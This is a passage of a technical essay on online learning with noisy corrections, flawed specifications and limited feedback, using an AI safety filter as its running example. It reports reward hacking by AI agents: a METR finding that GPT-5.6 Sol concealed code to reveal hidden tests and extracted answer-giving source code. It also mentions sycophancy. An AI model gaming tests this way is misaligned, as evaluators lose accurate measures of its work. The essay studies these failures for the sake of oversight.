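The formal version compares the model with an aligned one, which does what the developers want. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can change the total value, and let $m$ be the number of decisions made before a retrained model takes over. The goal is to keep the gap between the two models' total value over $T$ decisions within a constant times $\rho\, m\sqrt{T}$. Regret is the right tool because it equals this gap. Suppose the aligned model starts out making every decision, and the actual model takes them over one at a time. Each handover lowers the total value by at most $\rho$, and the sum of these losses is the regret.

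A long delay before retraining can make the guarantee meaningless. Suppose each of a million decisions can gain or lose one dollar, and the constant is 1. With a delay of ten decisions, the permitted loss is \$10,000, or 1% of the amount at stake. With a delay of 1,000 decisions, it is \$1 million, the full amount at stake.

The argument's author concedes that little of this can be proved for neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model in many small steps, and its $\sqrt{T}$ regret bound requires the loss to be convex, or bowl-shaped, which a neural network's loss is not. The case for expecting a similar result anyway is heuristic. If training can't find the best settings, that limits the aligned model too, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find. The argument also assumes that developers can measure the value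 of each decision exactly, and it excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources. Even at low stakes, a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

### When a mistake can't be repaired

Regret bounds allow any number of mistakes as long as the average is good, so they don't protect against a single mistake that does irreparable harm. Suppose each mistake by the filter has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such harm. Ten thousand mistakes carry a total risk of about 1%. At a 1% error rate, the filter makes ten million mistakes in a billion requests, and the total risk is more than 99.99%.

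*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner in this position that can consult a mentor. In each round the learner sees an input and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the score is the product of these probabilities, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The learner never sees the probabilities. It can transfer advice between similar inputs, because taking the mentor's action for one input on a different input adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. The paper calls this property *local generalization*.

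Even with this help, a learner that asks too rarely can fail almost every time. Suppose there are a million rounds, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the learner may ask 1,000 questions. The input range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides the safe action in each. If we take the constant to be 1, a wrong action causes catastrophe with probability 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, where the risk is highest, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there, so it acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

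Plaut and colleagues prove the general version. If the number of questions the learner asks grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches 0 while the mentor's approaches 1.

The worst case needs ever more independent sections as the number of rounds grows. The paper's positive theorem excludes that case by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the learner knows and that has finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are random and not too concentrated. The learner runs a randomized weighted vote over the policies in the class. It asks for advice at random to update the weights, and also whenever no earlier advice on a similar input supports the action it is about to take. The vote limits the number of mistakes, while checking for similar inputs limits how dangerous each mistake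 can be. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the learner asks for advice goes to zero, as does its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to settings where actions permanently change what happens next and the learner must also earn rewards. Its proof relies on realizability, the assumption that some policy in the class predicts the mentor's actions perfectly, because the usual regret bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ were too weak for the last step. This is easier to satisfy than having a perfect candidate, because the mentor may make mistakes. But a team of reviewers who disagree with each other doesn't follow one fixed policy, so it may not satisfy the assumption.

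The share of rounds with questions falls slowly when each input takes many numbers to describe. With ten numbers per input and a million rounds, the 2025 bound allows questions in about 53% of rounds, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Getting down to 1% would take $10^{44}$ rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of past examples could reduce this considerably.

For the filter, asking for help means sending a request to a human reviewer. Referring all 40,000 ambiguous requests would send reviewers 4% of the traffic, and it would help only if they could get information about the sender that the filter lacks. The theorems also assume the learner can measure perfectly how far a new input is from earlier ones. A real detector of unfamiliar inputs makes errors, and an attacker can search for dangerous requests that the detector rates as familiar.

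## Allowing for wrong corrections

Suppose one of the 1,024 lists, the target, is right on every request, but the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes. The target includes the pathogen detector. The filter blocks a dangerous request that sets off only this detector, and the reviewer mistakenly says it should have been allowed. The staff remove the detector, which leaves 512 lists, none of them the target. Since they never put a detector back, the filter now allows every such request, so one wrong correction can cause an unlimited number of mistakes.

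The error may take a while to show up. Suppose the staff are next told, correctly, to allow a harmless request that contains code, so they strike the code detector too. Then a dangerous request that sets off both detectors gets through. No list agrees with all three corrections, though any two are compatible. The staff now know that something is wrong, but the correction that exposed the problem was correct.

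### A budget of disagreements

To allow for wrong corrections, the learner discards a rule only after it has disagreed with more than $k$ corrections. If at most $k$ corrections are wrong, the target is never discarded. The number of mistakes the learner makes then depends on how the remaining rules vote.

Take $k=5$. Halving with a fresh start whenever the version space is empty makes at most $5 \times 11 + 10 = 65$ mistakes. Weighted majority, which halves a rule's weight at each disagreement, makes at most $2.41 \times (5 + 10)$, or 36. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, lowered this to 26 with a method called *binomial weights*. Their bound is the largest $q$ for which

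$$2^q \le |H| \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{q}{i}.$$

The left side is smaller than the right at $q=26$ (67.1 million against 85.7 million) but larger at $q=27$ (134.2 million against 104.0 million), so the bound is 26.

To see why it holds, suppose the filter made 27 mistakes. Give each list one variant for every way of choosing at most five of those 27 occasions, with the list's answer reversed on the chosen occasions. That makes 101,584 variants per list, or 104 million in all. The filter follows the majority of the remaining variants, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them, and none would remain after 27 mistakes. But one variant of the target list has its answer reversed exactly where the corrections were wrong. That variant matches every correction and can't be eliminated, so the filter can't make 27 mistakes.

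The staff need to store only each list's number of disagreements, because that determines how many of its variants survive. On the first request, every list contributes 83,682 votes for its own answer and 17,902 for the opposite one. A list with five disagreements has a single vote left, and a sixth disagreement removes it.

*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) retells a puzzle by Stanislaw Ulam to which the same kind of counting applies. Someone thinks of a number up to a million and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Twenty questions are enough if every answer is true. If the person may lie once, 24 questions are too few. The lie could be in any of the 24 answers or in none, which gives 25 possibilities for each number and 25 million cases in total, but 24 answers can distinguish only 16.8 million.

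The bound of 26 limits how often the filter disagrees with the corrections, including the wrong ones. The filter may also agree with a wrong correction, which is a mistake that nobody records. This can happen at most five times, so the filter is actually wrong at most 31 times.

Binomial weights depend heavily on a correct value for $k$. Cesa-Bianchi, Helmbold and Panizza (1998) warn that the method can fail if the best rule disagrees more often than assumed, whereas weighted majority still has a bound when it is badly tuned. Setting $k$ to 50 for safety raises the binomial bound to about 137, even if only five corrections are wrong. Weighted majority needs no estimate of $k$, and its bound is 36 mistakes if five corrections are wrong and 144 if fifty are. For most patching processes, I expect that not needing an estimate matters more than the ten mistakes that binomial weights save.

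### What the best possible learner can do

Filmus and colleagues call a sequence of corrections *$k$-realizable* if some rule in the class disagrees with at most $k$ of them. The sequence can include corrections that contradict each other, such as "allow" and "block" for the same request. They determine how many mistakes the best learner makes in this setting, for every class and every $k$.

The best mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee is again the depth of a mistake tree. In the original tree, each path needed a rule that gave every answer along it, but here the rule may differ from up to $k$ of those answers. The best deterministic learner allows every rule $k$ disagreements. For each request, it works out how many disagreements each rule would have left after either answer, and predicts the answer that would leave the deeper tree. As with the Standard Optimal Algorithm,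 each mistake lowers the depth by at least one.

For a class of Littlestone dimension $L$, the optimal number of mistakes is $2k$ plus a term of order $L$, plus at most a term of order $\sqrt{kL}$. Each additional wrong correction therefore adds roughly two mistakes for a deterministic learner. The filter shows why. An adversary sends nine requests that each set off a different detector and contradicts the filter every time, which leaves two lists that differ only in the tenth detector. The adversary then sends 11 requests that set off only the tenth detector and contradicts the filter each time. The better of the two lists disagrees with at most five of these corrections, so the sequence is permitted, and the filter has made 20 mistakes. The optimum for the ten detectors therefore lies between 20 and 26.

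When the number of wrong corrections, $k$, is large, a randomized filter makes only about one expected mistake per wrong correction. For 1,024 rules and $k=5$, an older bound that Filmus and colleagues quote gives about 16 expected mistakes. They also handle an unknown $k$ by running an optimal randomized learner for every possible value and combining the predictions. This adds roughly the square root of the optimal number of mistakes, up to logarithmic factors.

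### How the errors arise

A limit of five wrong corrections might suit a small project, but a process that runs for years will keep receiving wrong corrections at some rate, and the guarantee then depends on what sets that rate.

Suppose an adversary may falsify 1% of all answers. Over a million requests, it can answer the first 980,000 truthfully and still have 10,000 false answers left to give. It then sends 20,000 requests that set off only the pathogen detector, and says "allow" for half and "block" for the other half. The learner can't tell which half is true, so it makes at least 10,000 real mistakes for one of the two possible targets. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of requests. Bshouty distinguishes a stricter version, in which the limit must hold at every point and not just at the end, but that doesn't prevent these mistakes, because the adversary gives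 its false answers last.

It makes a large difference if the limit applies to the *corrections* instead, meaning only the occasions when someone says the filter was wrong. Let a fraction $p$ of them be false, and let the staff change the weights only on those occasions. After $M$ corrections the target's weight is at least $(1/2)^{pM}$, while the total is at most $1{,}024 \times (3/4)^M$. Hence

$$M \le \frac{10}{0.415 - p},$$

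which is 31 corrections if 10% are false and 86 if 30% are. A gentler penalty than halving extends the guarantee to any fraction below one half. At one half it fails for good, because an adversary can contradict the filter forever on a single request. The argument also assumes that an answer nobody objected to was right.

Independent random errors are much easier to handle. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023), in *Robust Online Classification*, start from an earlier result about labels that flip with probability at most $\eta$, where $\eta$ is below one half. The adversary chooses the requests and may vary the flip rate below that limit, but it can't choose which labels flip. The expected number of mistakes against the *true* labels is then at most

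$$\frac{\log |H|}{1 - 2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}},$$

however many requests arrive. With the logarithm to base 2, this is 25 mistakes for the filter at a flip rate of 10%, about 120 at 30% and about 495 at 40%. If every label flips at 10%, then over a million requests about 100,000 labels are wrong, and even the target disagrees with all of those. A developer who scored the filter against the labels would see a 10% error rate that never improves, although the filter had made only a couple of dozen real mistakes.

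This works because any request on which a wrong rule differs from the target provides evidence against that rule. At a 10% flip rate, the label matches the target nine times out of ten. Wu and colleagues extend the result to other kinds of noise, provided that the labels for different true answers stay statistically distinguishable. For infinite classes with finite Littlestone dimension, their bound grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of requests. Going from a thousand requests to a million multiplies the bound by about 3.6.

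| Wrong answers | Mistakes against the answers given | Mistakes against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| At most $k$, maliciously chosen | bounded | bounded, at most $k$ more |
| A fixed fraction of all answers, maliciously chosen | grow in proportion to requests | grow in proportion to requests |
| A fixed fraction, below half, of corrections to the filter | bounded | bounded, if every real mistake is reported |
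| Independent flips at a rate below half | grow in proportion to requests | bounded for a finite class, slow growth for finite $L$ |
| Any number, maliciously chosen | no useful bound | no useful bound |

These results are for finite classes except where $L$ appears in the table. The guarantee can still hold when wrong corrections are chosen maliciously, as in the first and third rows.

### False counterexamples

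In the query game, a wrong correction is a counterexample to a proposal that was right on that instance, or a counterexample that comes with the wrong answer. In the example of rounding lengths up to a multiple of eight, the store holds two true corrections, that lengths 1 and 2 should both give 8. A flawed test then reports that length 8 should give 16. The synthesizer can satisfy all three corrections by adding 8 and rounding down to a multiple of eight, which is wrong for every length that is already a multiple of eight. When the checker then correctly reports that length 16 should give 16, no candidate fits the store. The loop stops and reports that the sketch has no solution, although the correct program was among the 1,024 candidates.

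*A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) allows for such errors. Each piece of feedback is right with some probability above one half, and otherwise it may be wrong in the most harmful way. The framework arranges the candidates in a graph where correct feedback always lies on a shortest path from the proposal to the target. For the risk score, the graph can be a line of 1,024 cut-offs. A true counterexample points towards the target, but a false one may point away from it, so the learner should shift weight along the line instead of deleting every cut-off on one side.

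A false "yes" is a different problem because it ends the loop with a wrong candidate. If the checker accepts a wrong candidate 10% of the time and its errors are independent, requiring it to accept three times cuts the risk to 0.1%. Repetition doesn't help if the checker always gives the same answer to the same question. Bshouty calls such a teacher *persistent*.

*Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011) gives a version of halving that uses many counterexamples together rather than acting on single ones. It draws many random batches of instances and, for each batch, asks for one instance that the current majority vote gets wrong. If more than a third of the batches yield a mistake, it discards every rule whose error count on the returned examples exceeds a ninth of the number of batches, which is more than ten errors with 90 batches. A second phase refines the result. Reaching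 an error rate within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule's rate $\eta$ takes about $d\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the VC dimension for yes-or-no answers. If the best rule errs on 2% of instances, getting within one percentage point takes about $4d$ queries, and getting within a tenth of a point takes about $400d$.

### Error rates in real corrections

Software tests are a common way to check AI-written programs, and they can be wrong quite often. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model repairs real software and tests decide whether the repair works. At least 59.4% of the problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. This figure doesn't estimate the rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that models often failed, and flawed tests are more likely among those. The 138 problems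 are 27.6% of the benchmark, so if all the others were sound, the overall rate would be about 16%. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same kind, and found about 30% of its tasks broken.

A flawed test is persistent, so the theorem about independent flips doesn't cover a learner that meets it repeatedly. The share of false corrections can also rise as the learner improves. Suppose 82 of 500 problems have tests that reject every correct repair. A model that repairs half of all problems correctly gets 291 rejections, of which 41, or 14%, are false. If it improves to 90%, it gets about 124 rejections, of which about 74, or 60%, are false. That share is past the point where the bound for a fixed fraction of corrections fails.

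For preference labels, where a rater picks the better of two responses, disagreement between two raters also gives an estimate of the flip rate. If they disagreed on 25% of pairs, and only because of independent flips, the flip rate would be about 15%, and the formula for random flips would allow about 34 mistakes with 1,024 rules. But some of the disagreement may be a real difference in taste, and this estimate misses errors that both raters share.

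### Finding the wrong corrections

The clearest sign of a wrong correction is another correction that gives the opposite answer for the same request. Either one of them is wrong or the request leaves out something the answer depends on. Finding less direct contradictions requires searching for a small set of corrections that no candidate can satisfy all at once. In the rounding example, the corrections for lengths 1, 8 and 16 form such a set, and dropping any one of them makes the rest satisfiable. A developer who checks these three by hand will find the flawed test.

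The dual Helly number $K$ from the discussion of proper learners limits how large these sets need to be. The staff never have to look at more than two corrections at a time for cut-offs, but they may need to look at all 1,024 for the one-prompt rules. If the target is in the class, every contradictory set contains at least one wrong correction, so six such sets, no two of which share a correction, contain at least six wrong corrections and show that a budget of $k=5$ was too low.

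Fixes that keep being reversed are another warning, but only if the answer for the *same* request changes back and forth. A cut-off that moves up and then down may be converging by bisection. If halving exceeds its limit by making an 11th mistake on the 1,024 lists, either a correction was wrong or no list is fully right. To find out which, the staff can send the disputed requests to fresh reviewers. Careless errors will mostly disappear, but reviewers will keep disagreeing about requests that really are ambiguous. If the corrections come from a flawed test, someone has to read the test to find the flaw.

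Contradictions are much rarer with a large neural network, because it can often memorize a wrong answer to one prompt without changing its answers to others. Training may then fit every correction, including the wrong ones, without revealing a conflict. The developer has to check the corrections for errors directly, for example by having a random sample labelled again.

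## Comparing the checker's specification with what the designer wants

The loop can end with a program the designer doesn't want, even if every correction is accurate and the checker applies its specification perfectly. It stops when the checker finds no more counterexamples, and a counterexample is only a violation of the written specification.

Let $S(x,y)$ mean that the specification accepts output $y$ on input $x$, and let $W(x,y)$ mean that the designer would accept it. A candidate $p$ passes if $S(x,p(x))$ holds for every input $x$. Passing guarantees what the designer wants only if $S(x,y)$ implies $W(x,y)$ for every input and every output that a candidate could give. If $S$ allows an output that $W$ forbids, the checker may never refute a candidate that gives that output, no matter how many rounds it runs. The checker may also refute a program that the designer would accept, if $S$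 forbids an output that $W$ allows.

The checker in the 2014 paper by Jha and Seshia has a gap of the first kind. It returns a counterexample only when the candidate accepts something that the target rejects, so a candidate that accepts nothing passes. For the filter, the equivalent specification is "no dangerous request gets through". If the target's list has two detectors, all 256 lists that include both pass. One of these is the full list of ten, which blocks every request that sets off any detector.

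### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in order. The synthesizer proposes a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list is in order, so the checker finds no counterexample and the loop ends.

The developer could try several ways of tightening the specification. The table shows what each one allows on the input 3, 1, 3.

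| Specification | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | the empty list |
| It is in order and contains the same values as the input | 1, 3 |
| It is in order, with the same values and the same length | 1, 1, 3 |
| It is in order and is a permutation of the input | none |

A permutation contains each value exactly as often as the input does. The input 3, 1, 3 has three permutations, and only 1, 3, 3 is in order. So for plain numbers, the last specification allows only one output for each input.

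The checker's specification allows more than one acceptable output if the program sorts customer records by age. Two customers of the same age can appear in either order, so a file with 20 such pairs has about a million acceptable outputs, but the designer may want customers of the same age to stay in their original order. The specification also doesn't limit how long the program runs or what else it does to the file.

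### Graders who share a bias

When people judge the outputs, their judgement is the specification. Graders' random errors tend to cancel out, but a shared bias does not.

Suppose the filter's reviewers always want to block requests that name a private person, while the target allows them. The reviewers' answers then match the target's list plus one extra detector. That longer list is also among the 1,024 candidates, so the filter reaches it after at most ten corrections. If 3% of requests set off the extra detector but none on the target's list, the filter wrongly blocks 3% of its traffic from then on. The reviewers still measure an error rate of zero. Their corrections don't contradict each other, so the search for contradictions from the previous section finds nothing.

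Adding reviewers helps correct a bias only if most reviewers don't have it. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. If 70% of the reviewer pool shares a bias, a majority of three is wrong 78% of the time on the requests the bias affects, and a larger panel is wrong more often. The ratings behind ChatGPT's sycophantic update may have had this kind of bias, if users tend to reward agreement.

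A developer who suspects a bias can test for it with pairs of cases that differ only in the suspected feature, such as the same answer with and without flattery. Such tests won't reveal a bias that nobody has thought of.

### Where the faults in verified software are

Formally verified software is a good place to look for this gap, because a proof removes most other kinds of error. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several machines. They reviewed the code, wrote tests and used a fuzzer, a tool that disturbs the network and the disk to provoke failures. They found 16 bugs:

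- 11 were in the *shim layer*, the unproven code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools. One of these made the tools report any program as verified if the prover had crashed.
- Two were in specifications.

They found no bugs in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching, whereas users and developers of four mature unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented protocol bugs, and the remaining faults were in the assumptions behind the proofs. For example, one system's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its code sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

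One of the two specification bugs was a check that repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail. The other is more debatable. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of a system called IronFleet, disabling the code that stops a duplicated request from running twice. The altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew the specification didn't cover this and didn't regard it as a bug. Someone who built an application on IronFleet could easily have assumed that the specification did cover it.

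*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes a similar pattern in a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. None of the problems found were in the verified parts, and most were in the final step, which prints the instructions.

AI coding agents can produce the same kind of fault. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote security software along with machine-checked proofs. In their code for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, one routine packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proofs passed the checker, and the smallest version passed its tests. Only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the error.

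### Models that pass without doing the task

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, studied how AI agents deal with flawed specifications. They used CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written formal reference specification. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, had to write programs and prove them correct. An audit found that 80 of the reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding.

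The most common type of flaw, found in 15 problems, was "P and Q" where the author meant "if P then Q". Suppose a specification should say that *if* a list has any items, the output is the largest. If it says that the list has items *and* the output is the largest, no program can satisfy it on an empty list. An agent that tries to prove a program correct will run into this kind of flaw, but a specification that is too weak doesn't prevent a proof. The three agents proved programs correct against flawed specifications in 34, 33 and 24 problems, more often when the flaw made the specification weaker. These proofs don't establish that the programs do what the English descriptions ask, though this doesn't mean that the agents were cheating or that all those programs were wrong.

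In other cases a model does get around the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task the model concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

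The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting cheating as success treats the automatic score as the specification. Counting it as failure is closer to what METR wants to know, but depends on METR noticing the cheating and may underrate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and says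 that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### Reviewing and testing the specification

The most direct remedy is to compare the specification with its purpose. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that human and independent review of specifications written by AI agents found defects, including some in the published standards the agents were working from. The paper also warns that reviewers can share the same misunderstanding, whereas a proof can at least be checked with several provers. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used a panel of language models to audit specifications and describes the panel's verdicts as evidence rather than proof.

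Another method is to write the specification twice, independently, and try to prove the two versions equivalent. In the CLEVER audit, this comparison exposed most of the flawed references, while attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half. The comparison can't expose an error that both versions contain. A successful proof can also be uninformative, because under CLEVER's definition any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent.

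*Mutation* means breaking a program on purpose to test its specification. If the developer changes a working sorting program so that it drops the last item, and the checker still accepts the changed program, the specification has a gap. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes a developer who made 32 faulty versions of one program and checked that the prover rejected each one.

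Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet. Their tool made random changes to three functions, and took on average 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a version that no longer filtered out duplicates but still passed. A person has to choose the functions and decide whether each version that passes is wrong. The method finds only the gaps in the specification that its random changes happen to expose.

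The specification can also have consequences that are easier to judge than the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one operation could change the counter to any value. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes a search for conditions that can't fail because the program never reaches them. This search helped find specification bugs, some several years old, in code that others had already verified.

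### Hidden tests and single questions

A developer can also keep some tests secret so that the synthesizer can't fit its program to them. But a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs still passes 100 random tests 37% of the time, and it takes 299 tests to bring this below 5%. Repeated attempts weaken the protection. If a pipeline submits ten such programs with independent faults, the chance that at least one passes all 100 tests is about 99%. A capable model may also find the hidden tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

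A program can show a person single cases on which two readings of the task disagree, much as CEGIS can do with two candidate programs, and the person can choose the right output instead of reviewing a whole specification. For sorting, the person could choose whether [3, 1, 3] should become [1, 3] or [1, 3, 3]. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that interactive methods make developers significantly more accurate on benchmark problems, but that choosing which questions to ask is an open problem.

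These questions can only distinguish among readings the program has generated. Sosso and colleagues asked the Claude agent to list every admissible reading of each problem where its earlier attempt hadn't matched the reference. The reference was sound for 24 of these problems, and one of the agent's readings provably matched it for only nine of the 24.

### Patching the checker too

If a designer notices a bad program that passed, they can add a requirement that rules it out. For a finite class $H$, this doesn't lengthen the worst case, because each added requirement eliminates at least one candidate, just as a counterexample does. The limit of $|H|-1$ therefore applies to the total number of counterexamples and added requirements. The intended program must be in the class and meet all the requirements, and the designer must notice every bad program that passes.

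The count also assumes that nobody removes a requirement, since removing one could let refuted candidates back in. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that an organisation under pressure to release may weaken a specification until the code passes, and that this is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement. The paper recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code.

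For many tasks nobody can write an adequate specification, so developers train a model to act as the checker. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives mistake bounds for such a *learned verifier*. The verifier reads a language model's step-by-step solution and either accepts it or names the first step it judges wrong. An expert then reveals the correct verdict. The verifier makes a *soundness* mistake when it accepts a wrong step and a *completeness* mistake when it rejects a correct one.

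A majority vote over 1,024 candidate verifiers makes at most ten mistakes, as with halving. But a verifier that must never accept a wrong step has to reject anything that any surviving candidate rejects. If each candidate rejects exactly one of 1,024 solutions, a different one for each candidate, like the rules that each block one prompt, the verifier may wrongly reject 1,023 of them. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it doesn't need to make any others.

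For any class of $n$ verifiers and a budget of $k$ soundness mistakes, Balcan and colleagues show that the total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest $m$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{m}{i} \le n.$$

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Bound on all mistakes, for 1,024 verifiers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

The developer also has to train the verifier on the situations that the verifier's own verdicts create. In an example from the paper, the verifier wrongly rejects a model's good step, and the model then starts to propose a bad step that it never showed the expert. A verifier trained only on records of the expert's work has probably never seen that step. Unless such a verifier rejects a substantial share of good steps, it can let errors through at a rate higher by a factor proportional to the VC dimension.

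The bounds assume that one verifier in the class agrees with the expert on every step. They count mistakes against the expert's verdicts, so if the expert is consistently biased, the verifier learns the bias and the count doesn't include the resulting errors. Balcan and colleagues leave noisy feedback and classes without a perfect verifier as open problems. In their basic model, the verifier checks only whether each step is valid, not whether it makes progress. A solution made of true but irrelevant statements would pass, like the empty list in the sorting example, unless the expert also rejects irrelevant steps.

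The expert must also give the correct verdict on solutions that the verifier accepted. An expert who reviews only rejected solutions never corrects the verifier's wrong acceptances.

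## Accounting for failures nobody reports

In the prediction game, the learner finds out after every trial whether it was right, so every mistake produces a correction. A deployed system gets less information. A student whose request is wrongly blocked by the filter may complain, but when the filter wrongly allows an attacker's request, the attacker has what they wanted and nobody reports the mistake.

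### Reviewing only the blocked requests

Suppose reviewers check every request that the filter blocks and none that it allows. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long analysed this kind of feedback, where the learner sees the right answer after only one of its two possible predictions, in 2000 under the name *apple tasting*. The name comes from a toy problem described in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021). A learner in a packing plant must learn to spot rotten apples by sight, but finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, note that spam filters get the opposite feedback, because users read the mail that gets through and often never check the mail that is blocked.

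For the ten detectors, it matters a lot whether reviewers see the blocked requests or the allowed ones. Seeing only the blocked requests changes nothing, because striking detectors off the full list never lets through a request that the filter should block. All of the method's mistakes (at most ten) are therefore wrongly blocked requests, which the reviewers see.

If reviewers see only the *allowed* requests, the filter can learn that a request should go through only by allowing it. An adversary first sends a request that sets off all ten detectors. Only the empty list would allow it, so when the reviewer says it should have been blocked, that eliminates one list. The adversary then sends the requests that set off nine detectors, then eight, and so on, and each wrongly allowed request eliminates one more list. Blocking all these requests wouldn't solve the problem, because if the target allows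 one of them, reviewers would never see the mistake and the filter would repeat it forever. There are 1,023 ways to set off at least one detector, so the adversary can force 1,023 mistakes.

The same reasoning gives the worst case for the other two classes of 1,024 rules, if the learner is deterministic and its limit must hold for any number of requests.

| Class | Every answer revealed | Only blocked requests reviewed | Only allowed requests reviewed |
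|---|---|---|---|
| Lists drawn from ten detectors | 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| Cut-offs for a score from 1 to 1,023 | 10 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Rules that block exactly one of 1,024 prompts | 1 | 1,023 | 1 |

A simple learner from Raman and colleagues achieves the figures in the last two columns. If at least one surviving rule makes the kind of prediction that reviewers check, the learner makes that prediction too. Reviewers therefore see all its mistakes, and each mistake eliminates at least one rule.

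Wrong corrections also do more damage under this feedback. In the earlier example, a reviewer mistakenly had the pathogen detector removed, and a later correction contradicted that decision. If nobody reviews allowed requests, nobody discovers the contradiction.

### Three rates of growth

For an infinite class, the mistakes may never stop. Raman and colleagues proved that in a realizable problem, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ requests grows in one of three ways. If reviewers see only the blocked requests, these classes are examples:

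- It stays constant if each rule allows exactly one prompt and blocks all others. The learner blocks everything until a reviewer objects, and that one mistake reveals the prompt to allow.
- It grows as $\sqrt{T}$ if each rule blocks exactly one of infinitely many prompts.
- It grows in proportion to $T$ for cut-offs on a real-valued score, which no learner can handle even with full feedback.

The classes differ in how many *hidden* mistakes, here wrongly allowed requests, the learner has to risk to keep its wrong blocks within a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. This assumes the learner sees every answer. In the first class, it doesn't have to risk any hidden mistakes. In the second, it has to risk one, since otherwise it would have to block every new prompt. For real-valued cut-offs, no number of hidden mistakes is enough. The *effective width* $W$ is one more than the number the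 learner has to risk, so it is 1, 2 and infinite for these classes, respectively.

Raman and colleagues define $W$ by taking mistake trees and cutting each path short once it contains $w$ answers of "block". $W$ is the smallest $w$ for which the trimmed trees have bounded depth. Every finite class has $W=1$. If $W$ is finite and at least 2, the number of mistakes grows as $\sqrt{(W-1)T}$, up to a constant factor.

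An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a million requests consist of 1,000 different prompts, each sent 1,000 times, and the target blocks one of those prompts. The filter can find that prompt only by blocking prompts and seeing the reviewer's verdict. Trying them all can produce nearly 1,000 wrong blocks, while never trying the right one lets through 1,000 requests that should have been blocked.

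Helmbold and colleagues' method spreads these trials at random. It runs a learner designed for full feedback, and whenever that learner would allow a request, the method blocks it with probability $\sqrt{M/T}$, where $M$ is the maximum number of hidden mistakes the learner can make. If the learner itself wrongly blocks at most $M_+$ requests, the expected total number of mistakes is at most $M_+ + 2\sqrt{TM}$. For the one-prompt rules, the learner allows everything until its first mistake, so $M=1$ and $M_+=0$.

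| Requests | Chance of a random block | Lower limit for any learner | Upper limit for this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 1% | 12.5 | 200 |
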